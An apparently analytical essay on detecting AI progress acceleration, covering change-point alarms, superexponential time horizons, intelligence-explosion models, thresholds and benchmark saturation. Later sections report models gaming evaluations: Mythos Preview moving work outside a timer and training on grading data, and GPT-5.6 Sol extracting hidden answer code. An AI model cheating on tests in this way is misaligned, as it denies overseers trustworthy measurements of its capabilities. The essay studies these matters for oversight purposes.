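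For a change in slope, there is a rough formula for the shortest average delay that any method can achieve:

$$T \approx \left(\frac{6\,\sigma^2 d \,\ln N}{r^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

In this formula, *σ* is the standard error of a score, *d* is the time between releases, *r* is the increase in pace, and *N* is the average number of releases between false alarms. The cube root appears because the gap between the new scores and the old line grows with time. Doubling the gap makes a score four times as strong as evidence, so the total evidence grows with the cube of the time since the change. With the numbers from the example and an *N* of about 2,000, the formula gives a little over 6 months for a doubling of the pace and a little over 14 months for the smaller speed-up. A more sophisticated rule could therefore do little better than the simple one.

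According to the formula, halving the measurement error shortens the delay by 37%, testing twice as many models shortens it by 21%, and accepting ten times as many false alarms shortens it by only 11%. Anyone who wants earlier warnings should therefore spend money on more precise tests before accepting more false alarms.

Simulations by Ho and colleagues gave similar results. When they raised the noise eightfold, detection took 4.1 times as long on average, close to the fourfold increase the formula predicts. Detection was 27% faster when every simulated model sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference, although they tried only twofold, fourfold and eightfold increases. The simple alarm behaves similarly in that range because it needs two releases however fast progress becomes.

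Their method caught a doubling sooner than the alarm in the example, but it also raised many false alarms, at a rate as high as 54% in some conditions. One reason is that the method fits the date of the bend as well as its size. With many possible dates to try, it can often find one after which random errors happen to slope upwards. Ho and colleagues recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further, alongside other evidence. They call their procedure ad hoc and suggest that established sequential testing methods, which include CUSUM, might do better.

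### A jump or a new slope?

The alarm in the example can't distinguish a one-off leap from a lasting change of pace. Suppose a new model scores 5.8 points above the old line, which is five months of progress at 14 points a year. Either a single leap or a doubling of the pace five months earlier could have put it there. If the next model is also 5.8 points above the line, the alarm sounds, even though progress since the leap has continued at the old pace.

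Only later releases can show which explanation is right. The last column of this table gives the standard error of the new pace if a monitor estimates it only from the releases since the first high score:

| Months after the first high score | Points above the old line after a single leap | Points above the old line if the pace doubled | Standard error of the new pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 | 5.8 | No estimate possible |
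| 2 | 5.8 | 8.2 | 17 points a year |
| 4 | 5.8 | 10.5 | 8.5 points a year |
| 6 | 5.8 | 12.8 | 5.4 points a year |

The monitor has to distinguish a rate of 14 points a year from a rate of 28. After two months, the standard error is larger than the difference between them. The difference exceeds twice the standard error only after six months and four releases. Distinguishing a leap from a 1.3-fold speed-up by the same standard would take eight releases, or 14 months.

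Claude Mythos Preview caused this confusion in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, named after the higher of Anthropic's two slope estimates, explored what would happen if the jump marked a new trend. It estimated the model's horizon at 87 hours and doubled it every month, reaching more than five working years by the end of 2026. It called this unlikely and said the model was probably an outlier. METR's November results, which put recent models' horizons at about a working week, support that caution.

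Even the size of the jump depended on which index was used. Todd reports that outside estimates placed Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's existing trend, although it was well above the trend on Anthropic's own index.

Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the models released by the autumn could still argue for a single step at Mythos followed by the old pace. But METR also had scores from models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), including new unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up since October 2025 from 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

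Zvi concludes that the single-step explanation no longer works. The interval excludes an unchanged pace, but an average over the whole year includes the jump itself, so the strongest evidence is that the unreleased models kept moving further from the old trend line. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the apparent speed-up would be a return to normal.

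### When progress slows down

A slowdown is harder to detect than a speed-up of the same proportion. If the pace halves from 14 points a year to 7, each release falls a further 1.2 points behind the old line. An alarm set off by two releases in a row more than 4 points below the line will sound after ten months, compared with six months after the pace doubles. Even if progress stops completely, the gap grows only as fast as it does after a doubling, so detection still takes six months.

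Charts that show only record-setting releases make this worse, because they leave out the months without a new record. In one version of its data, Epoch AI carried the best score forward to every later day, so a long wait for a new record counts as slow progress. A monitor could also include every major release, whether or not it sets a record.

An apparent slowdown may have nothing to do with the pace of research. Scores flatten when the tests become too easy for the best models. The public trend also flattens if companies withhold their strongest models, as Anthropic did with the three models that METR examined. Before concluding that progress has slowed, a monitor would need to know that scores have also flattened on harder tests and that developers are not withholding stronger models.

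Claims of a slowdown also warrant stronger evidence than claims of a speed-up. A false alarm about faster progress leads a company to prepare some safeguards earlier than necessary, but a mistaken belief that progress has slowed may lead it to postpone safeguards it will soon need. A monitor can account for this in CUSUM by keeping two running totals, one for scores above the line and one for scores below it, and setting a higher alarm level for the second.

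### What to do after the alarm

A monitor's first job is to check the measurement. Retesting some older models with the same tasks and software as the new one would show whether the test had become easier, in which case the older models' scores would rise too. Recalculating the index without its newest benchmarks would show whether one of them was responsible for the whole change.

The monitor should then ask the developer what it did differently. In September 2024, anyone could see that OpenAI had introduced a new kind of model, long before there were enough scores to fit a new trend line. When the monitor knows that the method changed, it has a reason to start a new trend at that date and doesn't have to search the data for the sharpest bend. A known change in method doesn't prove that the faster pace will last, but it makes a fluke less likely.

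While a leap and a new slope look alike, forecasters can plot both lines and give a date for each. Companies and governments should probably prepare for the earlier date where this takes little money or effort, for example by ordering security equipment or drafting rules. More disruptive steps, such as halting training, could wait for a review after an agreed number of releases. In the example, four releases would be enough to identify a doubling. Setting the number in advance would prevent a company from repeatedly asking to wait for one more release.

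Testers would detect a change of pace sooner if a developer gave them several versions of a model during training instead of one finished product every two months. These extra scores would help less than the same number of scores from separate models, because versions of the same model probably share many of their errors.

If the faster pace is confirmed, the monitor has to reset the alarm to the new trend line. Otherwise, scores that keep rising faster than the old line will trigger it at every release, and the monitor won't notice a second acceleration. But establishing the new line takes several releases, so for about six months after a break the monitor can't reliably tell whether the pace has changed again. In a takeoff, further accelerations would be likely during those months.

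## How much warning is left if growth turns superexponential

The alarms described so far detect a single change from one steady pace to a faster one. In a takeoff, the pace would keep increasing, and each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the last. Some forecasters think horizons must eventually grow this way even if AI systems do none of the research. If they are right, a monitor who waits for clear evidence could use up most of the remaining time.

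### Why the doublings might have to get shorter

An AI system that can do any task that takes a skilled professional ten years must double its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can do, four more times to reach 160-year tasks. On an exponential trend with four-month doublings, that takes another 16 months. Yet it is hard to name a skill that people need for a 160-year task and not for a ten-year one. The argument for superexponential growth is that an AI system will at some point match people on tasks of every length, which would make its horizon infinite. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so the doublings would have to start getting shorter.

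The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote AI 2027, relies on this argument. METR calls the argument good, though its researchers have continued to forecast exponential growth.

Another version concerns the skills that AI systems lack. If a system can do one-hour tasks but not ten-hour ones, it must lack some skill, such as keeping track of which parts of the job it has finished. The list of such weaknesses is finite, and most of them probably show up on fairly short tasks. Going from six-minute jobs to one-hour jobs takes many new skills, but going from one-day jobs to ten-day jobs takes few. If developers fix these weaknesses at a steady rate, later doublings in task length will take less time.

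Software engineering (SWE) may be an example. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes how AI systems handle very large projects when a program can check the result. They write tests, run them, fix what fails and repeat, so they can usually recover from a bad decision. A system that can do this can presumably take on a project twice as long by repeating the loop more times. According to the post, horizons at 50% reliability are already "well into" superexponential growth.

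One reader told the AI Futures Project that even a superintelligent AI would be a finite system whose time horizon might grow from 100 years to 1,000 and then 10,000, but would never be infinite. The group agreed that exponential trends are generally much more common, but still expects this one to turn superexponential.

METR times only successful human attempts, which also makes very long tasks look more achievable than they are. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but many excellent mathematicians had tried and failed. An AI system that solved half of all such problems would have a horizon of only seven years, yet it would outperform nearly every expert. The trend could therefore pass human ability at a finite task length without accelerating first.

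The skills argument also depends on the last few skills being no harder to learn than the first. They may take longer to learn, because developers have far fewer examples of year-long projects to train on than of hour-long ones.

I think the most important objection is that a horizon measures AI against people. Suppose researchers had rated chess programs by how long a grandmaster would need to think about each move to beat them. The rating would have climbed for decades and then shot up to infinity when the programs overtook the best players, even if the programs were improving at a steady pace. Superexponential growth in the horizon could likewise mean that AI systems are overtaking people on the tasks in the suite, without the underlying progress speeding up. That would still matter a great deal for a danger that depends on AI overtaking people, such as AI replacing a company's researchers.

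None of this shows when growth should turn superexponential. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) considered substantially superexponential growth plausible once AI systems could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability, a milestone it estimated was then four years away.

### A model of shrinking doublings

In the simplest model, the first doubling takes *D* months and each later one takes a fraction *s* less time than the one before. The second doubling then takes *D*(1 − *s*) months, the third *D*(1 − *s*)², and so on. Together, *n* doublings take

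$$T_n = D\,\frac{1-(1-s)^n}{s}$$

As *n* grows, (1 − *s*)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even an infinite number of doublings takes only

$$T_\infty = \frac{D}{s}$$

Suppose the first doubling takes four months, close to METR's latest figure of 3.6. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each takes 30% less, it becomes infinite after 13.3 months. Physical limits would stop any real system before then, so these totals are upper limits on how long the model could apply.

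The same formula works from any later point if *D* is the doubling time at that point, so the time left is always proportional to the current doubling time. When the doubling time has fallen from four months to two, half of the total time remains, which is 20 months in the slower case and 6.7 months in the faster one.

Nobody can act on the halving the day it happens. The estimate in the last section was that a monitor needs about six months to detect a doubling of the pace from new releases. Suppose that a company then needs three months to restrict access to its models, or twelve to make their weights much harder to steal. This is how many months would be left:

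| Each doubling is shorter by | Total time | When the doubling time has halved | After six months to detect it | After three more months to respond | After twelve more months to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 40 | 34 | 31 | 22 |
| 10% | 40 | 20 | 14 | 11 | 2 |
| 20% | 20 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 8 months too late |
| 30% | 13.3 | 6.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 months too late | 11.3 months too late |

Six months is too pessimistic when doubling times shrink slowly, because the horizon pulls ahead of its old trend well before the doubling time has halved. Assuming 14 index points correspond to three doublings of the horizon, the simple alarm from the last section would sound in month 20 of 40 if each doubling is 10% shorter than the one before. That leaves 20 months rather than 14. If each is 30% shorter, the alarm would sound in month 12, with 1.3 months left.

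In another way, the table overstates how much warning is left, because a model could become dangerous long before its horizon is infinite. In the 10% case, the horizon grows almost a hundredfold before the doubling time has halved. Starting from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours, the horizon would by then be nearly two years of full-time work.

The horizon doubled about every 7.6 months from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and about every 4.4 months from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. If each doubling took a constant fraction *s* less time than the one before, *s* would be about 7%, and the horizon would become infinite in a little over four years. But a single speedup in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, would explain the same figures with no steady shrinking of the doubling time.

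Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project leaned towards the second explanation in December 2025. He noted that other benchmarks had also sped up, although nobody expects them to grow superexponentially. He also noted that companies had begun to spend much more on reinforcement learning in 2024. He still thought it plausible, though unlikely, that the faster pace was the upturn his theory predicts a year or two before horizons rise to infinity.

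### When AI does the research

The second possible cause of shrinking doubling times is a real acceleration from the feedback loop behind a takeoff. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an analysis for Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) examine whether this could happen without new chips. They start from the point when AI systems can do every part of AI research.

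Their toy model starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. Ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling requires three papers, which the two researchers write in a month and a half. If each doubling keeps requiring 50% more papers than the last while the workforce doubles, each takes 25% less time than the one before. The first took two months, so the whole series ends after 2/0.25 = 8 months.

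If each doubling instead requires three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, so progress slows. The pace stays constant if the number of papers required doubles each time, because the workforce doubles too.

Economists' models of research express this with a number called the returns to research, *r*. For software, *r* is the number of times that AI software doubles in capacity whenever the total amount of research ever done on it doubles. Each software doubling therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the one before, and twice as many researchers share that work, so

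$$1-s = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2}, \qquad s = 1-2^{\,1/r-1}$$

When *r* is 1, *s* is zero and growth is exponential. The 10% and 30% cases in the table correspond to returns of about 1.2 and 2.1. Eth and Davidson collect estimates of *r* that Epoch AI made for several kinds of software, and the formula converts each one into a change in the length of successive doublings:

| Software | Central estimate of *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
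|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 19% longer |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 6% shorter |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 18% shorter |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | 23% shorter |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 | 39% shorter |

Image recognition is probably the most relevant of these to current AI, but its range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so progress could either speed up or slow down. These estimates also come from a period when human researchers' computing power grew every year. For AI research on a fixed stock of chips, Eth and Davidson guess that *r* is between 0.5 and 2. Each doubling would take twice as long as the last if *r* is 0.5, and 29% less time if *r* is 2. They put the chance of an accelerating feedback loop at 30% to 60% if nobody intervenes to stop it.

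Two bottlenecks could slow the loop. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and past progress in software may have depended on having more chips every year. But each experiment needs less computing power as software becomes more efficient, and researchers can often learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers with plenty of time could also design experiments more carefully and stop each one as soon as the result was clear.

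The other bottleneck is training each new model, which can take several months. If every training run took as long as the last, progress could not accelerate without limit. But developers could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next run. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 25% less time than the one before, an unlimited number of runs fits into eight months, by the same formula as before. If each takes only 10% less time, they fit into 20 months. Training time would then delay an explosion but not prevent it, giving people longer to prepare. When the AI Futures Project added training runs to its simulations in August 2026, the simulated takeoff became somewhat slower.

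The main problem for anyone watching the trend is that the strongest feedback starts only when AI systems do nearly all of the research, so monitors can't tell from earlier results how strong it will be. Progress would also start at a faster pace. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency has been doubling about every six months, and that adding many AI researchers could cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling takes one month and *r* is 2, the whole series of doublings would end in three and a half months, before a monitor who needs six months to detect a change could notice it.

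Progress could be fast even if the loop slows down. If the first doubling takes one month and *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and AI software still improves about thirtyfold in just under a year. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly as fast as today's total progress, including gains from new chips, but the improvement would come from systems that can already do all of their developers' research.

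### How much the forecasts depend on one number

The AI Futures Project's model has a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon gets. METR points out that changing this setting can move the model's forecast for the first automated coder, an AI system that could replace a company's entire coding staff, from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for choosing the right value.

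With Kokotajlo's other settings from December 2025, a purely exponential trend delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. But an exponential trend that doubled every four months reached it in 2030, only a year later than his accelerating trend. Two forecasts can therefore have similar dates but imply different amounts of warning. On the exponential trend, the last year before the automated coder looks much like the year before it, while on the accelerating trend much of the progress comes at the end.

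The setting matters so much because the forecast may have to cover many doublings. Kokotajlo wasn't sure whether an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one month or of 100 years, which are about ten doublings apart. Covering that gap takes 41 months if every doubling takes four months, but 13 months if each doubling after the first is 30% shorter than the last.

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had come to rely mostly on a different measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at the leading companies work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of about 20. He assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the date moves forward by only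 three months, because so few doublings remain.

That makes the forecast more stable, but uplift is harder to measure than horizons. Kokotajlo's estimate also draws partly on surveys in which employees probably overstate how much AI helps them. The group also forecasts from revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. The group finds this agreement somewhat encouraging but acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their existing beliefs. The AI Futures Project's earlier *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

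A similar number determines how fast progress goes after AI has taken over the research. In AI 2027, each doubling of research speed took about 30% less time than the last, as in the 30% case for horizons. In the December 2025 model's median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only the AI systems' judgement about which experiments to run improved. But the doublings got shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shrank at least as fast as in AI 2027. A company that plans only for the median case is ignoring a substantial chance of having almost no warning.

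### Evidence that both sides can explain

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) are not confident that more data will narrow these ranges. Their report, *When AI Builds AI*, describes a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible but disagreed widely about how likely it was. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be difficult either to detect extreme scenarios in advance or to rule them out.

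Their reason is that each side can explain results that seem to count against it. For example, current models struggle to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress sees this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress blames poor software tools and predicts that models will catch up quickly once developers improve them. When AI systems take over a growing share of research tasks, the person expecting fast progress sees the start of a feedback loop. The person expecting slow progress replies that these tasks were the easiest to specify and check, and that progress will stall on the rest.

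Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, shows why this disagreement can last so long. If AI did 90% of research tasks instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research could go at most ten times as fast. At 99% the limit would be a hundred times, and at 100% there would be no limit. Both sides could correctly predict the rise of automation to 90% and still disagree about the last 10%, which determines whether there is an explosion.

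Evidence about that last tenth may arrive very late. Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks on a ladder, from engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and proposing ideas, to setting the direction of a research programme at the top. Researchers have written several tests for the lower rungs, but the workshop's organisers knew of none for the top two. Data on progress there may not appear until shortly before AI systems can do everything. As a partial remedy, they suggest timing how long AI takes to climb from each rung to the next, but this is also trend tracking and would rely on very few data points.

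Outsiders might also miss the acceleration if it happens inside a company that uses its best models for research and doesn't release them. But AI systems that excel at AI research might still need a lot of data, or slow trial and error in the physical world, before they could do much outside the laboratory. That delay could give governments time to respond even after research had sped up, though the participants disagreed about whether there would be a delay.

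### Would a fixed threshold do better?

A capability threshold avoids the six-month delay because it doesn't require anyone to detect a change of pace. But it also gives less warning as doubling times shrink, because less time passes between the threshold and the danger.

Suppose the best horizon is 40 hours today and the next doubling will take four months. A company sets its threshold two doublings away, at 160 hours, about a working month. Suppose also that the danger begins four doublings after that, at 2,560 hours, and that testing and publication take two months. The table compares the warning from the threshold with the warning from a monitor who waits for the doubling time to halve and needs six months to detect the change. All times are in months from today.

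| Each doubling is shorter by | Model crosses the threshold | Danger begins | Warning from the threshold | Doubling time halves | Warning from the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 24 | 14 | Never | None |
| 10% | 7.6 | 18.7 | 9.1 | 20 | None |
| 20% | 7.2 | 14.8 | 5.6 | 10 | None |
| 30% | 6.8 | 11.8 | 3.0 | 6.7 | None |

The threshold gives more warning in every row, because the doubling time halves either after the danger begins or too soon before it for anyone to detect the change in time. A monitor could set the alarm for a smaller change, but small changes take longer to detect.

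The comparison favors the threshold by assuming that the company knew where the danger began and left four doublings of margin. With only one doubling of margin, the danger in the 30% case would begin two months after the crossing, just as the test results came out.

Trend tracking is still useful for choosing the threshold and for planning. A forecaster who assumes a steady four-month doubling time will expect the danger in month 24. That is about right if the doublings shrink slowly, but twelve months too late if each is 30% shorter than the last. The forecaster can allow for this by running the calculation with several values of *s* and preparing for an early date. Such forecasts give a year or more of notice when the pace is steady or changes slowly, but if it changes fast, they help only if people act on them before the data confirm the change.

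If the acceleration begins abruptly, when AI takes over the research, neither the horizon trend nor a threshold on the horizon is likely to give much warning. A threshold on research ability should give more, because a model would cross it before the feedback loop had run for long. Eth and Davidson recommend that companies test for that ability both before training a model and before releasing one. They would combine these tests with a rate threshold, such as five times the recent pace, and have companies disclose their measurements of software progress to trusted outsiders. They advise putting these measures in place before there are clear signs of an explosion, because once the signs appear it may be too late.

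The model also limits how much warning any threshold can give. However far the danger lies beyond the threshold, the warning can't exceed the time from the crossing to the end of the series, which is the doubling time at the crossing divided by *s*. In the 10% case, the doubling time at 160 hours is 3.2 months, so at most 32 months are left. In the 30% case, it is just under two months, so at most six and a half months are left. A company that needs a year to secure its models, and thinks the 30% case is a real possibility, can't wait for a model to cross the 160-hour threshold. It would have to start now, because only 13.3 months remain in total.

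## What happens when the tests saturate

A company that has to start securing its models before they reach a threshold needs to know how capable they are now. Its tests can show this only while the best models still fail some of them. Once those models pass nearly all of them, the tests have saturated, and further improvement no longer changes the scores.

Lee describes how models saturated MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to genetics. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't do much better without cheating.

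Saturation damages fixed thresholds and progress trends differently. When a model passes a rule-out test, the test can no longer provide reassurance, but everyone can see that. When a trend loses its newest points, the loss is harder to notice because the older points still form a neat line. The newest points matter most because any acceleration would appear there first.

### Anthropic's research tasks

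Anthropic used to rule out dangerous research ability with a suite of automated AI research tasks. It rated results by how long a skilled person would need to match them. In one task, making a piece of code run faster, a 300-fold speed-up counted as 40 hours of human work, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speed-up. The model passed the eight-hour mark on every task and the 40-hour mark on two thirds of them. Anthropic concluded that the suite "no longer provides evidence" that models fall short of its thresholds. It still publishes some results so that readers can compare models, but does not use them in its decision.

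Tasks with no maximum score still show differences between models, but these differences can be misleading. On one coding task, the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard software around it and a 427-fold speed-up with experimental software, which beat Mythos Preview's score. Mythos Preview also found new ways to cheat. In one task it moved the work to a part of the program that the timer didn't cover, and in another it trained a forecasting model on the data used for grading. Anthropic excluded the invalid runs and had people check the best ones.

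Outside testers gave Mythos Preview a problem based on unpublished machine-learning research. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test those four. Using an unpublished problem delays saturation, but a score out of five is very coarse, and the test saturates once a model finds all five insights. This problem also had clear and fairly quick feedback, so it may have been unusually easy to automate.

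### METR's measurement ceiling

METR's time horizon has no maximum score. When models start to pass the hardest tasks, its estimates become much less certain instead. With *β* = 1 in METR's formula, the odds that a model completes a task equal its horizon divided by the task's length. Suppose a suite has five 16-hour tasks and nothing longer:

| True horizon | Chance of passing all five | Chance of passing exactly four |
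|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 3% | 16% |
| 64 hours | 33% | 41% |
| 256 hours | 74% | 23% |
| 1,024 hours | 93% | 7% |

If a model passes all five tasks, its horizon could be 64 hours or a thousand. A single failure makes a thousand hours unlikely, so the upper limit of the estimate depends on one or two tasks. Roughly this happened with Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The longest tasks in the suite took people about 30 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the central estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

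METR had enlarged this suite only in January 2026. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) described even the enlarged version as nearly saturated. In May it added Mythos Preview to its chart as "at least 16 hours", with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

That lower bound couldn't show whether progress had sped up. If horizons had kept doubling every 131 days after Opus 4.6, the best model would have reached about 17 hours by the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If they had doubled every 89 days, it would have reached 19 hours. Both figures are consistent with "at least 16 hours", and so is a jump to 80 hours. By mid-August, METR hadn't added any later models to the chart, partly because its staff had limited time.

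The next model brought a different problem. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

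| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The first and last figures are about 4.6 doublings apart, or 16 months of progress at METR's latest rate. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could do honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that discarding the cheating attempts meant losing data from some of the most informative tasks.

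METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was reasonable for assessing one model, but an estimate based on the old trend can't show that the trend has changed.

The much longer tasks in METR's November revision let METR measure the newest models again, but such tasks are expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour to the people whose work it times, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would agree to spend weeks on one task. If the longest tasks in a suite took 160 hours, a model with a 40-hour horizon would be only two doublings from the suite's limit, and at 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach it in about seven months.

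### Joining new benchmarks to old ones

A capability index also becomes less precise as its benchmarks get too easy. Anthropic found that most of the benchmarks in its index were easier than Mythos Preview's level, which widened the error in that model's score. The formula behind the index shows why. For a benchmark with slope *α* and a model that scores *s*, a small error in the score produces an error in capability of

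$$\Delta C \approx \frac{\Delta s}{\alpha\,s(1-s)}$$

With a slope of 1, an error of one percentage point in a model's score changes its capability estimate by 0.04 units if the score is 50%, but by 0.21 units if it is 95%. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, 0.21 units corresponds to slightly more than one doubling of METR's horizon.

Adding harder benchmarks reduces this error, as long as some models take both the old tests and the new ones. Their scores on both determine how much capability a given rise in the new score represents. The trend can then continue long after the old benchmarks have saturated. Epoch AI says that a shortage of benchmarks covering enough releases mainly limited its search for an acceleration.

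But the models that take both tests are often close to the top of the old one, where small errors matter most. Suppose AI capability rises by exactly one unit a year. The old test has a difficulty of 0, the new test has a difficulty of 3, and both have a slope of 1. The models from years 2 and 3 take both tests, and the year 4 model takes only the new one. The year 3 model should score 95% on the old test. The table shows what happens if its score is about three points too high, perhaps because it had seen some of the questions in training, or about three points too low, perhaps because some questions are faulty:

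| Year | True capability | Estimate if the old score is 98% | Estimate if the old score is 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

The score of 98% makes the year 3 model look two units better than the year 2 model. The computer then gives gains on the new test twice their true value, and the estimated pace doubles after year 2. The score of 92% halves the estimated pace. Such an error can also hide a real acceleration. If the true pace had doubled after year 2, the year 3 model should have scored 98% on the old test, but if faulty questions held it to 95%, the index would show steady progress.

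A real index uses many models and benchmarks, so one bad score has much less influence. Anthropic's index is more sensitive to bad scores than most because few models and benchmarks link its internal results to Epoch AI's. Testers can reduce this sensitivity by introducing new benchmarks before the old ones saturate, and by linking them through models that score in the middle of both. METR uses human completion times to connect its old and new tasks, but its estimate of the recent pace of progress still changed when it revised its task suite in January.

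As older benchmarks saturate, the highest scores on an index also depend on which hard benchmarks remain. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's disagreed in the spring because Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's at the higher end. Two indexes that used to agree could therefore start to disagree just because different kinds of test have saturated in each.

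Stricter marking can restore some of a saturated test's range. METR's *Notes* summarise a study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to open-source software. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent AI agents' repairs that passed the automatic tests. If a model passes 90% of the automatic tests and maintainers would accept half of those repairs, its stricter score is 45%, far from the ceiling. But expert reviewers are slow and expensive, and they don't always agree.

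### Asking the staff

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but found the company's main evidence inadequate. That evidence was a survey of 16 employees, which Anthropic had turned to when its tests saturated.

The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people give any percentage.

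Five employees initially gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the people whose answers implied low risk. After these conversations, four put the chance below 50%, and one never answered directly. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had only summaries of the conversations. It pointed out that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. The survey also stated that its purpose was to help rule the threshold in or out, and it asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".

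METR also objected that ruling out full automation isn't enough. If AI systems did all the engineering and ran and analysed every experiment while people only chose the direction, progress could still be much faster.

METR was willing to call the risk very low because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. A developer can't get evidence from public use before it releases a model, or for a model it uses only internally.

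Staff surveys don't saturate, because people can always report that the latest model helps them more, but the answers are hard to interpret. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. At Anthropic, staff using the company's best internal model in October said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, which The Indian Express reports was double the figure from a few months earlier. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae. Changes in the answers would be more informative if companies asked the same people the same question each time and compared some of the answers with measured results.

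### Measuring what people and AI can achieve for the same money

METR's proposed expenditure horizon compares costs instead of task lengths. METR (2026) defined it in July as the budget at which people become more cost-effective than an AI agent. Agents often make cheap early gains and then get stuck, while people keep finding improvements.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of that time went on ideas that didn't work. If an agent quickly finds a 1% improvement and then gets stuck, its expenditure horizon is about $2,500, because paying people to find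 the same improvement would cost that much.

The agents started from a highly optimised program and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 improved the program by about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, compared with the roughly $250,000 of human effort behind the contest's record.

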